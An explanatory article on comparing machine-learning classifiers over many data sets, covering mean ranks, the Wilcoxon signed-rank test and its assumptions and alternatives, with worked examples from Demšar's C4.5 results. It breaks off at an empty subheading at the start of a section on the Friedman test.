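# Comparing classifiers across many data sets: mean ranks and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

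## What is being compared, and why data sets are the sample

Machine-learning researchers often want to know which of several learning algorithms works best in general. They usually train every algorithm on each data set in a collection and compare their scores on examples not used in training. The collection may hold a dozen data sets or more than a hundred, on subjects as different as tumours, mushrooms and credit applications. One algorithm rarely scores best on all of them, so the researcher needs a way to combine the scores into an overall comparison and to judge whether the result could be due to chance.

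A common procedure for comparing classifiers across data sets grew out of Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). The researcher ranks the classifiers on each data set (1 is best) and averages each classifier's ranks over all the data sets to get its mean rank. For each pair of classifiers, she then runs a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes account of the sizes of the wins and losses. She also draws a diagram in which a bar joins classifiers whose difference is not statistically significant.

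Strictly speaking, a classifier is a function that assigns an example to a class, and a learning algorithm is the procedure that produces such a function from data. In the literature on these comparisons, "classifier" generally means the algorithm.

### The score table

The comparison starts from a table with one row per data set and one column per classifier. Demšar writes N for the number of data sets and k for the number of classifiers, which together form the pool. The rows below come from his example, which compares four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 public data sets. One version is plain; one tunes m, the smallest number of examples allowed in a leaf; one tunes cf, a confidence setting; and one tunes both. The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier places a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing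 gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

| Data set | C4.5 | C4.5+m | C4.5+cf | C4.5+m+cf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.609 | 0.685 |
| lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | 0.866 | 0.875 |
| mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | 0.614 | 0.669 |

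A single cell can summarize many runs. One run means training the classifier on part of a data set and scoring it on the rest. Because the result depends on which examples land in which part, researchers repeat this, most often by cross-validation. They cut the data into equal parts called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and rotate until every fold has served as the test set. Each of Demšar's cells is an average over five folds. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each of 54 data sets, so each cell summarizes 100 accuracies. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers 101 studies, in which ten folds were the most common choice and the number of repetitions ranged from one (26 studies) to 100 (6 studies).

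A researcher can score each fold and average the scores, or pool all the held-out predictions and compute one score from them. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that the two results can differ when folds have unequal sizes or when the score is nonlinear, such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Demšar deliberately leaves run-to-run variation in the scores out of the finished table. He requires only that each score be a reliable estimate, and prefers that all classifiers use the same splits.

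### Significance testing in brief

Suppose someone suspects that a coin is biased and plans to toss it ten times. Her null hypothesis, the possibility she hopes to rule out, is that the coin is fair. She chooses a significance level, conventionally 0.05, and will reject the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. She gets nine heads. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences a fair coin can produce, 22 are at least this lopsided in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.02 and she rejects the null hypothesis. Eight heads would have given a p-value of 0.11, and she would not have rejected the null hypothesis.

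She can make two kinds of error. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the coin is fair is a Type I error, and the significance level caps its probability. Failing to reject it when the coin is biased is a Type II error. Power is the probability of avoiding a Type II error, and it depends on the size of the bias and the number of tosses. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, she will detect the bias only about 15% of the time with ten tosses, but about 78% of the time with fifty. A nonsignificant result after ten tosses is therefore weak evidence that the coin is fair. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the coin is fair.

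For classifiers, each toss is a data set, and heads means that classifier A beats classifier B on it. If the two are equally good, A should win on about half the data sets. The sign test applies the coin-toss calculation to A's wins.

### One data set or many

Asking which classifier is better on a particular data set is different from asking which tends to be better on data sets of that kind, and a good answer to one question may not answer the other. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of a company that sells an e-mail program and must pick a learning algorithm for filtering junk mail. The company has one task, so results on classifying mushrooms are of no use to it. Someone who proposes a new general-purpose algorithm, however, wants to know how it will do on problems that nobody has tried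 yet. Dietterich listed nine statistical questions of this sort, eight of them about a single area of application. He called the ninth, which is about several areas, "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning" and left it to future research.

What he did study was the choice between two algorithms on one small data set, and his results explain why the one-data-set question is awkward. The popular method of the time was to split the data at random into training and test parts many times, note the difference in error between the two algorithms each time, and apply a paired t-test to the differences. With J splits, a mean difference d and a sample variance s², the statistic is

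t = d / √(s² × 1/J).

Dividing by J makes sense only if the J differences are independent, but they come from overlapping data. If each test set takes a third of the data, two random test sets share a third of their examples on average. In ten-fold cross-validation the test sets do not overlap, but any two training sets share eight of the ten folds.

Dietterich demonstrated the problem with two imaginary algorithms that had the same overall error rate but were each weak on a different half of the population. A sample that happens to contain more of one half will favour one of the algorithms. Every new split comes from the same unbalanced sample, but the t-test treats each split as new evidence, so the rate of Type I errors rose as he added splits. He concluded that nobody should use the t-test on random splits. The t-test did better on ten-fold cross-validation, although its Type I error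 rate was still up to twice the target. For algorithms fast enough to run ten times, Dietterich recommended a new test based on five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out what the t-test leaves out. If the J differences all have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, then the variance of their mean is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).

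The second term shrinks as J grows, but the first does not. The sample variance s² estimates only σ²(1 − ρ), so dividing it by J leaves out the first term. Multiplying s² by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) instead of 1/J corrects this. Nadeau and Bengio could not estimate ρ well from the data, so they replaced it with the share of the data used for testing. With n₁ training and n₂ test examples, the multiplier becomes 1/J + n₂/n₁. This approximation would be correct if a classifier's loss on an example depended on the number of training examples but not on which ones were used.

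Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a more elaborate relative of it on a data set called anneal. The mean difference over 100 folds was 1.94 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.58. The corrected statistic is 3.52 (p = 0.00065), while the uncorrected one would have been about 12.3. The difference is still significant, but with 100 folds the correction divides every t by about 3.5, so an uncorrected value between roughly 2 and 7 stops being significant. More repetitions would not help much, since n₂/n₁ would stay at one ninth.

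O'Connell and Speiser (2026) have since proved an exact version of this division in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. They split the variance of a cross-validated score into sampling variance, which comes from the particular examples collected, and split noise, which comes from randomly assigning those examples to folds. Repeating the cross-validation reduces the split noise but not the sampling variance.

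### The data set as the unit

Demšar avoided this difficulty by treating each data set as one observation. He uses folds and repetitions only to get a good estimate of each classifier's performance on each data set. The test uses the variation between data sets, and overlap between the splits of one data set does not make the results on different data sets depend on one another. The sample size is N, the number of data sets, which he says can be as small as five and is usually well below 30.

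Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting observations as independent when they are not. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in a single run and reports a sample size of a million, when the run is only one observation. By the same reasoning, Benavoli and colleagues had a sample of 54 data sets, even though they had 5,400 pairs of accuracies. This assumes that the data sets are independent of one another, which is uncertain for public benchmark collections.

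Testing each data set separately and counting the significant results does not show whether one classifier is better across many data sets. Benavoli and colleagues ran the corrected test on each of their data sets, and 19 of the 54 differences were significant. The other 35 can still be evidence, as an example from Demšar shows. He imagines a comparison in which algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of a thousand data sets, but never by a significant margin. Chance could explain any one of those wins but hardly all thousand, and a researcher who counts only significant wins would report nothing.

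Dietterich objected to tests across data sets before Demšar proposed his, because they ignore how uncertain each comparison is. A data set with fifty test examples counts as much as one with fifty thousand. The objection is fair, and Demšar requires reliable scores but leaves the experimenter to get them. The harm is probably limited, though. If the noise in each data set's scores is unrelated to the noise in the others and favours neither classifier, it reduces the test's power but does not produce the high rate of false alarms that Dietterich found with repeated splits.

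### Commensurable scores

The simplest summary of a score table is the average of each column. Averaging assumes that the scores are commensurable, meaning that a difference of a given size means the same thing on every data set. In the table above, tuning m raises the AUC by 0.017 on breast cancer wisconsin and by 0.047 on rheum, so the raw gain is almost three times as large on rheum. But tuning removes about 37% of the distance to a perfect score on breast cancer wisconsin and only about 12% on rheum. The table gives no basis for choosing between these two measures.

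Some scores change with the data even when the classifier stays the same. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of a classifier that catches 68% of positive cases and correctly clears 96% of negative ones. Its F1 is 79.1% when half the cases are positive and 55.7% when only 5% are. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, make a similar criticism of research on imbalanced data, where one class is much rarer than the other. The benchmarks in that research have class ratios from 1.8 to 130, and an F1 averaged over them mixes the quality of a method with the difficulty of the data sets.

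Demšar also worries about outliers. Over his 14 data sets the total gain from tuning m is 0.217, and two of them, lymphography and rheum, supply half of it. A paired t-test across data sets has both problems because it tests that same average difference. Rescaling the scores has not easily solved them. Geoffrey Webb, who had doubted in 2000 that error rates from different domains are comparable, used geometric means of ratios instead, but Demšar observed that this amounts to averaging the logarithms of the scores. The signed-rank test makes a weaker assumption, that a larger difference on one data set counts for more than a smaller one on another.

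Demšar allows averaging scores across closely related problems, such as records of one disease from several hospitals, and the mean keeps information about the size of differences that ranks discard. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tabular data, reports both mean ranks and averages of scores standardised within each data set. Practice varies elsewhere. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (Hayler, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on prediction from linked database tables and found that papers consistently average the raw AUC for classification, which gives most weight to tasks with large absolute differences. For tasks that predict a number, papers divide the error by that of a reference model before averaging, but the reference model varies between papers. One average mixes raw errors whose scales differ by orders of magnitude.

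### What papers did before 2006

Demšar reviewed five years of proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, to see how researchers compared classifiers in practice. Of the 491 papers, 174 compared at least two classifiers by some performance score. The percentages below refer to those 174.

| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
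| Papers comparing classifiers | 19 | 45 | 25 | 31 | 54 |
| Accuracy as the only score (%) | 68 | 60 | 80 | 58 | 67 |
| Any procedure for reaching an overall verdict (%) | 53 | 44 | 44 | 26 | 45 |
| Mean score across all data sets (%) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| t-test between two algorithms (%) | 16 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| t-tests of one algorithm against the others (%) | 5 | 11 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| t-tests of every pair (%) | 16 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
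| Counts of wins, ties and losses (%) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Counts of significant wins, ties and losses (%) | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 6 |

In most years, more than half of the papers printed a score table without a significance test. The rest relied almost entirely on t-tests, and only a few papers a year corrected for running many tests at once. Few papers averaged scores over data sets, which Demšar took as a sign that the community found such averages meaningless. He warned that the figures are approximate because some papers did not describe their methods clearly.

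Demšar instead recommended the signed-rank test for two classifiers and, for more than two, a comparison of mean ranks with follow-up tests. Researchers have adopted these tests unevenly. Intharah and colleagues audited 71 studies of imbalanced data, chosen largely for their influence, and found that the share that used no significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. Of the 71 studies, 19 cite Demšar for their tests. In software defect prediction, where researchers train classifiers to find faulty code, the 2026 audit found significance tests in only 46 of its 101 studies.

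## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two classifiers

To compare two classifiers, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which needs only their two columns of the score table. Frank Wilcoxon published the test in 1945 for paired measurements of any kind. In *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, a critique of how search engine researchers use it, Urbano (2026) notes that Wilcoxon wanted to simplify calculation in the days before computers. Ranks are small whole numbers, which are easier to add by hand than the squares of decimals.

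### The calculation

Suppose a researcher compares classifiers A and B on N data sets.

1. Subtract A's score from B's on each data set.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The smallest gets rank 1 and the largest rank N. Differences of equal size share the average of the ranks they cover.
3. Add up the ranks of the data sets on which B won, and call the sum R+. Add up the ranks of the data sets on which A won, and call it R−.
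4. Take the smaller of the two sums as the test statistic T.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if T is no larger than the critical value for N.

The ranks from 1 to N add up to N(N+1)/2, so R+ and R− should both be near N(N+1)/4 if neither classifier is better.

Demšar illustrates the calculation with plain C4.5 as A and C4.5 with tuned m as B. The rows below are sorted by the size of the difference in AUC.

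| Data set | C4.5 | C4.5+m | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 | 5 |
| liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 | 6 |
| breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 | 7 |
| voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 | 8 |
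| breast cancer wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 | 9 |
| wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 | 10 |
| primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 | 11 |
| cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 | 12 |
| rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 | 13 |
| lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 | 14 |

Neither version wins on lung cancer or mushroom. Demšar splits the ranks of such zeros evenly between the two sums, and ignores one zero if their number is odd. The sums are then

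R+ = 1.5 + 3.5 + 5 + 6 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 93

R− = 1.5 + 3.5 + 7 = 12

The two rank sums add up to 105, as they should for 14 data sets. T, the smaller of the two, is 12. This is below 21, the critical value for N = 14 at the 0.05 level, so Demšar rejects the null hypothesis that the two versions perform equally well.

### Where the critical value comes from

If the two classifiers are interchangeable, a difference of a given size is as likely to favour one as the other. With the ranks held fixed, each is therefore equally likely to have a positive or negative sign, independently of the others. N data sets give 2^N equally likely patterns of signs, and the p-value is the share of patterns whose positive and negative rank sums are at least as unequal as those observed.

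With three data sets there are eight patterns, and over those eight R− takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6. For larger N, a computer need not list the patterns. If u(N, w) is the number of patterns in which R− equals w, then

u(N, w) = u(N−1, w) + u(N−1, w−N),

because the largest rank, N, either carries a plus sign and adds nothing to R−, or carries a minus sign and adds N.

For N = 14 there are 16,384 sign patterns. R− is 12 or less in 70 of them, and R+ is 12 or less in another 70, so the two-sided p-value is 140/16,384, or 0.0085. The same method gives a probability of 0.049 that T is 21 or less and 0.058 that it is 22 or less, so the critical value at the 0.05 level is 21. With only five data sets, a classifier that wins on all of them still gets a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant at that level.

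For large N a normal approximation is close enough. Under the null hypothesis each rank i enters R+ with probability one half, so it contributes i/2 to the mean and i²/4 to the variance. Adding over all the ranks gives

z = (T − N(N+1)/4) / √(N(N+1)(2N+1)/24).

In the example, the mean is 52.5 and the standard deviation is 15.9, so z = (12 − 52.5)/15.9 = −2.54. This is below the usual threshold of −1.96, and the p-value is 0.011, slightly larger than the exact count gives.

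Researchers also run the same calculation on pairs that are not data sets. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, compared two versions of a reward function for software agents that assign electric cars to charging stations. They had one pair for each of seven random seeds, so they could compute the test exactly from all 128 sign patterns. A significant result in such a design would be evidence about other seeds in the same simulated city, but not about other cities.

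### Zeros, ties and rounding

Demšar's way of treating zeros is one of several. Wilcoxon recommended dropping them, and most software does so by default. Dropping lung cancer and mushroom leaves 12 data sets, which are ranked again from 1. Adult and iris tie for ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. Ionosphere has rank 3, liver disorders 4, breast cancer 5, and so on up to 12 for lymphography. R− is 1.5 + 5 = 6.5 and R+ is 71.5. The critical value for 12 data sets is 13, so the result is still significant. Of the 4,096 sign patterns for these ranks, 15 have an R− of 6.5 or less, which gives a p-value of 0.0073.

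The Python library SciPy offers both treatments and a third from a 1959 paper by John Pratt. Pratt's method ranks the zeros along with the other differences, then leaves their ranks out of the sums. On the C4.5 data it gives R− = 10.5 and an exact p-value of 0.0078. All three treatments agree on these data because there are only two zeros and the other differences strongly favor one classifier.

Pratt objected to dropping zeros because it can reward a classifier for doing worse. Suppose that B beats A on 11 of 13 data sets, ties on one, and loses on one by the largest margin of all. Dropping the tie leaves 12 data sets, with R− = 12 and a p-value of 0.034. If B narrowly loses on the tied data set instead, all 13 data sets count, R− is 1 + 13 = 14, and the p-value falls to 0.027. The extra loss makes the evidence for B look stronger. Pratt's own method avoids this, with a p-value of 0.024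 for the tie and 0.027 for the loss. Conover (1973), in *On Methods of Handling Ties in the Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test*, compared the large-sample efficiency of the two methods and found that each is better in some situations. A paper whose score table has many zeros should therefore state which method its author used.

Ties between nonzero differences cause a smaller problem. The ranks are then no longer the whole numbers from 1 to N, so standard tables are only approximately right. According to its documentation, SciPy uses the exact distribution for up to 50 pairs if there are no ties or zeros. If there are any, it goes through every sign pattern for up to 13 pairs and uses the normal approximation for more, including Demšar's 14 data sets. It warns that the approximation may be inaccurate at that size.

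Many ties come from rounding. Demšar advises against rounding differences to one or two decimals because the test loses power. On his own data, rounding to two decimals does almost no harm, changing R− from 12 to 12.5. Rounding the AUCs to one decimal does far more harm, because 11 of the 14 differences become zero. The remaining three all favour the tuned version, which gives a p-value of 0.25.

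Rounding error in computer arithmetic can also break ties. SciPy's documentation has an example with four pairs in which three differences should all have a size of 0.05. Binary subtraction leaves them unequal at around the seventeenth decimal place, so the program gives them different ranks and returns a one-sided p-value of 0.5625 instead of 0.5. Computing the differences first and rounding away the meaningless digits before running the test fixes this. In a borderline case, Moumni and colleagues gave different ranks to two differences that agreed to 15 significant figures.

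### The t-test and the sign test on the same data

A paired t-test across data sets uses the differences themselves. The 14 differences have a mean of 0.0155 and a standard deviation of 0.0204, so the standard error is 0.0204/√14 = 0.0054 and t is 2.85. With 13 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.014.

The t-test is the most sensitive of the three tests when the differences are normally distributed. According to Demšar, it has two statistical weaknesses besides its need for commensurable scores. First, with fewer than about 30 data sets it requires the differences to be normal, which is not guaranteed for classifiers, and tests of normality have little power on samples that small. Second, a single extreme difference inflates the standard error, which can make the result less significant even when that difference favours the better classifier. If tuning had raised the AUC on lymphography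 to 1.000 instead of 0.838, the mean gain would have risen to 0.027, but t would have fallen to 1.72 and the p-value would have been 0.11. The signed-rank result would not have changed, because lymphography already has the highest rank.

The sign test ignores the sizes of the differences. Demšar counts 11 wins out of 14 for the tuned version, including one of the two ties, because he argues that ties support the null hypothesis and should not be discarded. His table of critical values requires 11 wins out of 14 at the 0.05 level, so he calls the difference significant. The table matches the normal approximation N/2 + 1.96 × √N/2, which gives 10.7 here. In an exact calculation, 470 of the 16,384 possible sequences have 11 or more wins, so the two-sided p-value is 0.057. If the researcher drops the ties, there are 10 wins out of 12 and the p-value is 0.039. Whether the exact sign test gives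 a significant result therefore depends on how the two ties are treated, although they made almost no difference to the signed-rank test.

Statisticians compare tests by their relative efficiency, the ratio of the sample sizes that two tests need for the same error probabilities when samples are large. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) gives the signed-rank test an efficiency of about 0.95 relative to the t-test when the differences are normal, and no less than 0.86 otherwise. The sign test's efficiency is only 0.637 with normal differences, so it needs about 157 data sets to match the t-test with 100. When large differences are more common than under a normal distribution, the signed-rank test can be far more efficient than the t-test.

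On a particular score table, though, the sign test can have a smaller p-value than the signed-rank test. Wilcoxon's 1945 paper used the heights of 15 pairs of corn plants, each pair with one cross-fertilized and one self-fertilized plant. The cross-fertilized plant was taller in 13 pairs, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.007. But the height differences in the other two pairs were large, with ranks 10 and 14, so T is 24 and the signed-rank p-value is 0.041.

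Some researchers apply the sign test only to wins that are significant on their own data set, because they consider the rest random. Demšar replies that a significance test cannot separate random differences from real ones, so a p-value of 0.06 does not make a win random. His example of a thousand narrow wins shows what a count of only significant wins can miss. The filter can also discard most of the sample. If only four of the 14 differences had been significant, all in favor of the tuned version, a sign test on those four would give a p-value of 0.125.

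### What the test assumes

The count of sign patterns is correct if the differences are independent and, under the null hypothesis, each is distributed symmetrically about zero, so that +x is as likely as −x for every x. The differences need not all come from the same distribution, so one data set may produce differences of a few thousandths and another of several hundredths.

Geyer (2003), in *Stat 5102 Notes*, compares the assumptions of the sign test, the signed-rank test, and the t-test. All three assume independent observations from a single distribution. The sign test requires only that this distribution be continuous, the signed-rank test also requires it to be symmetric, and the t-test requires it to be normal. Geyer calls symmetry a fairly restrictive assumption and the signed-rank test "bogus" for skewed data.

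One version of the null hypothesis is that A and B are interchangeable. Swapping their labels then flips the sign of each difference without changing the distribution, so the differences must be symmetric about zero. But two classifiers can be equal on average without being interchangeable. For example, B may beat A narrowly on most data sets and lose badly on a few, so that the average difference is zero but the distribution has a long tail on one side.

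Urbano measured how much this matters in information retrieval, where researchers compare search systems over a set of queries. Surveys suggest that about a quarter of papers in the field use the signed-rank test. He took 53,703 pairs of systems from 15 rounds of a public evaluation series and computed the skewness of their differences, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. The skewness was above roughly 0.5 in half of the pairs and above 1.5 in a tenth. He then simulated differences with a true mean of exactly zero and recorded how often each test rejected at the 0.05 level, where a sound test should reject 5% of the time.

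| Skewness | t-test, 50 pairs (%) | Signed-rank, 50 pairs (%) | t-test, 500 pairs (%) | Signed-rank, 500 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 15.6 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 45.2 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | 14.1 | 5.1 | 75.7 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 31.6 | 5.4 | 99.2 |

When the differences are skewed, the t-test improves as the sample grows because it needs only the mean of the differences to be roughly normal, which follows from the central limit theorem. The signed-rank test gets worse because a larger sample makes it more sensitive to the skewness. When the differences were symmetric but very heavy-tailed, both tests' Type I error rates stayed near 5% at 50 pairs. Urbano blames textbooks for the signed-rank test's reputation as the safe option. He reviewed 25, and about half did not mention that the test assumes symmetry.

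Other simulations in his field had reached the opposite conclusion and recommended the signed-rank test. Urbano thinks the way they generated the null hypothesis may explain the conflict. In those simulations, both systems came from the same model, so the systems were interchangeable and their differences symmetric. Both sets of simulations can therefore be right, and the disagreement is about which null hypothesis matters.

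The criticism applies in part to comparisons of classifiers across data sets. Urbano's null hypothesis is that two systems have equal mean scores, which is a natural choice when every topic uses the same measure. Demšar distrusts such means when the data sets are unrelated. If the null hypothesis is instead that the classifiers are interchangeable, the false alarms in the table do not arise. But rejecting that hypothesis does not prove that the winner has the higher average. Suppose that B beats A by about one point on 18 data sets and loses by about 15 points on two. The two losses are the largest differences, so R− is 19 + 20 = 39. This is well under the critical value of 52, so the test favours B even though B's average is about 0.6 points lower than A's.

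The differences between classifiers are probably skewed in many comparisons, particularly those between a method and an improved version of itself. The 14 C4.5 differences have a skewness of about 1.1, although so few values give only a rough estimate. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, the data should first be tested for symmetry. They skip this step, as others do, because it is cumbersome, would require a further correction for multiple testing, and cannot prove symmetry. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) recommends choosing between the sign test and the signed-rank test according to whether symmetry is a reasonable assumption for the data. Urbano's figures suggest that the damage is modest with a few dozen data sets and mild skewness. It would be serious for a comparison over several hundred data sets.

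### Why it is not a test of the median

Papers often describe the null hypothesis of the signed-rank test as a median difference of zero, as *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster et al., 2023) does. This is accurate if the differences are symmetric, because the median, the mean and the centre of symmetry then coincide, but it can be badly wrong if they are not.

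Take 40 data sets. A wins on 20 of them by about five points each and loses on the other 20 by about one point each. Half the differences lie on each side of zero, so the data give no reason to doubt that the median is zero. The sign test gives a p-value of 1. But the losses are the smaller differences and take ranks 1 to 20, while the wins take ranks 21 to 40. With A's wins as the positive differences,

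R− = 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210

R+ = 21 + 22 + … + 40 = 610.

The mean under the null hypothesis is 410 and the standard deviation 74.4, so z is −2.69 and the p-value is about 0.007.

Most people choosing a classifier would agree with the signed-rank result here, since A's wins outweigh its losses. But the test uses only how the differences rank by size, so the rank sums and the p-value would be the same if A had won by 1.1 points instead of five.

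### The Hodges–Lehmann estimate

A p-value does not measure how much better the winning classifier is. Each of the three tests has its own estimate of that difference, which is the mean difference for the t-test and the median difference for the sign test. Hodges and Lehmann (1963), in *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests*, showed how to derive such an estimate from a rank test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

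For the signed-rank test, the researcher averages the differences d₁ to d_N in pairs, computing (dᵢ + dⱼ)/2 for every pair of data sets, including each data set paired with itself. The resulting N(N+1)/2 numbers are called Walsh averages, and their median is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate.

The estimate corresponds to the test because R+ equals the number of positive Walsh averages. The average of two differences has the sign of the one that is larger in absolute value. A difference with rank r is larger in absolute value than r − 1 others, so it determines the sign of r averages, including its average with itself. The sum of the ranks of the wins is therefore the number of positive averages. In the example with 40 data sets, there are 820 averages. The 210 that pair two wins are positive, and so are the 400 that pair a win with a loss, which gives R+ = 610.

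For C4.5 there are 105 averages, of which 91 are positive, ten are negative and four are zero. Splitting the zeros evenly gives the two rank sums, 93 and 12. The median of the averages is 0.013, so the matching estimate is that tuning m raises the AUC by 0.013. For a 95% confidence interval, the researcher sorts the averages and leaves out the 21 lowest and the 21 highest, 21 being the critical value. The remaining averages run from 0.003 to 0.0275, which is the interval.

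| Test | p-value | Matching size | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paired t-test | 0.014 | mean | 0.0155 | 0.004 to 0.027 |
| signed-rank test | 0.0085 | Hodges–Lehmann estimate | 0.013 | 0.003 to 0.0275 |
| sign test | 0.057 | median | 0.008 | 0.000 to 0.022 |

The intervals are at the 95% level except for the sign test, whose nearest available level is 94.3%. The largest of the three estimates is almost twice the smallest because the differences are skewed. In Geyer's example of 15 observations with less skew, the mean is 9.28, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate 9.625 and the median 10.1.

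The estimate tolerates outliers well. Geyer shows that it stays bounded even when up to about 29% of the observations take arbitrary values, compared with none for the mean and half for the median. Hodges and Lehmann proved that its efficiency relative to the mean is the same as that of the signed-rank test relative to the t-test, so it is only slightly less precise than the mean when the differences are normal. For a bell-shaped distribution with much heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), Geyer's figures imply that the mean needs nearly twice as many observations to be as precise as the estimate.

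If the differences are not symmetric, the estimate targets the median of the average of two randomly chosen differences, which statisticians call the pseudomedian. Geyer doubts that anyone wants to know it, but for classifiers it can be read as the typical average gain over two data sets picked at random. In the example with 40 data sets it is about two points, the same as the mean. The p-value is still not valid, because without symmetry the distribution of R+ depends on the shape of the distribution of the differences.

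### Circular results

If B has a higher mean score than C, and C has a higher mean score than A, then B has a higher mean score than A. Signed-rank comparisons are not always consistent in this way, because the test ranks a separate set of differences for each pair of classifiers.

In a hypothetical example, three classifiers are compared on 48 data sets, in six groups of eight. Within a group, the classifiers finish in the same order on every data set, and each trails the one ahead of it by the same gap.

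| Data sets | Order, best first | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | B, C, A | 0.1 |
| 9–16 | C, A, B | 0.25 |
| 17–24 | A, B, C | 0.6 |
| 25–32 | A, B, C | 1.5 |
| 33–40 | C, A, B | 4 |
| 41–48 | B, C, A | 10 |

A beats B on the 32 data sets in the middle four groups and loses on the 16 in the outer two. The losses have the eight lowest ranks and the eight highest, which add up to 392 out of a total of 1,176. The p-value is 0.044, so A is significantly better than B. B loses to C only in the groups with gaps of 0.25 and 4, and C loses to A only in the groups with gaps of 0.6 and 1.5. The ranks of the losses add up to 392 in both comparisons, so B is significantly better than C, and C is significantly better than A. B has the best mean score, followed by C and then A.

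A complete circle of significant results requires a contrived table like this one. A milder inconsistency is common in practice, in which A does not differ significantly from B, nor B from C, but A differs significantly from C. These results do not contradict each other, because a nonsignificant result does not show that two classifiers are equal.

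## Mean ranks, the Friedman test and the critical difference diagram

A series of signed-rank tests can produce a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, because each pair of classifiers has its own set of differences. Mean ranks avoid cycles by giving each classifier a single number. For more than two classifiers, Demšar therefore starts from mean ranks, uses the Friedman test to check whether they differ by more than chance would allow, and then uses a follow-up test to find out which classifiers differ.

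### Ranking the classifiers on each data set

The classifier with the best score on a data set gets rank 1, the next best gets rank 2, and so on down to k. Tied classifiers each get the average of the ranks they would have taken, as tied differences do in the signed-rank test. On the adult data set, for example, the four versions of C4.5 have AUCs of 0.763, 0.768, 0.771 and 0.798, so their ranks are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

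| Data set | C4.5 | C4.5+m | C4.5+cf | C4.5+m+cf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (sample) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| breast cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cmc | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ionosphere | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| iris | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| liver disorders | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| lung cancer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| lymphography | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| mushroom | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
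| primary tumor | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| rheum | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| voting | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| wine | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rank sum | 44 | 28 | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| Mean rank | 3.143 | 2.000 | 2.893 | 1.964 |

C4.5+cf and C4.5+m+cf both have an AUC of 0.975 on the voting data set in Demšar's table, but he ranks them second and third, presumably from unrounded scores. The ranks in each row add up to 10, so the four mean ranks always average 2.5, or (k+1)/2 for k classifiers.

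A classifier's mean rank is one plus the average number of rivals that finish ahead of it on a data set, with a tie counting as half a rival. C4.5+m+cf has a mean rank of 1.964, so on average 0.964 of its three rivals finish ahead of it. A mean rank therefore depends on which rivals are included in the comparison.

### Two meanings of "rank"

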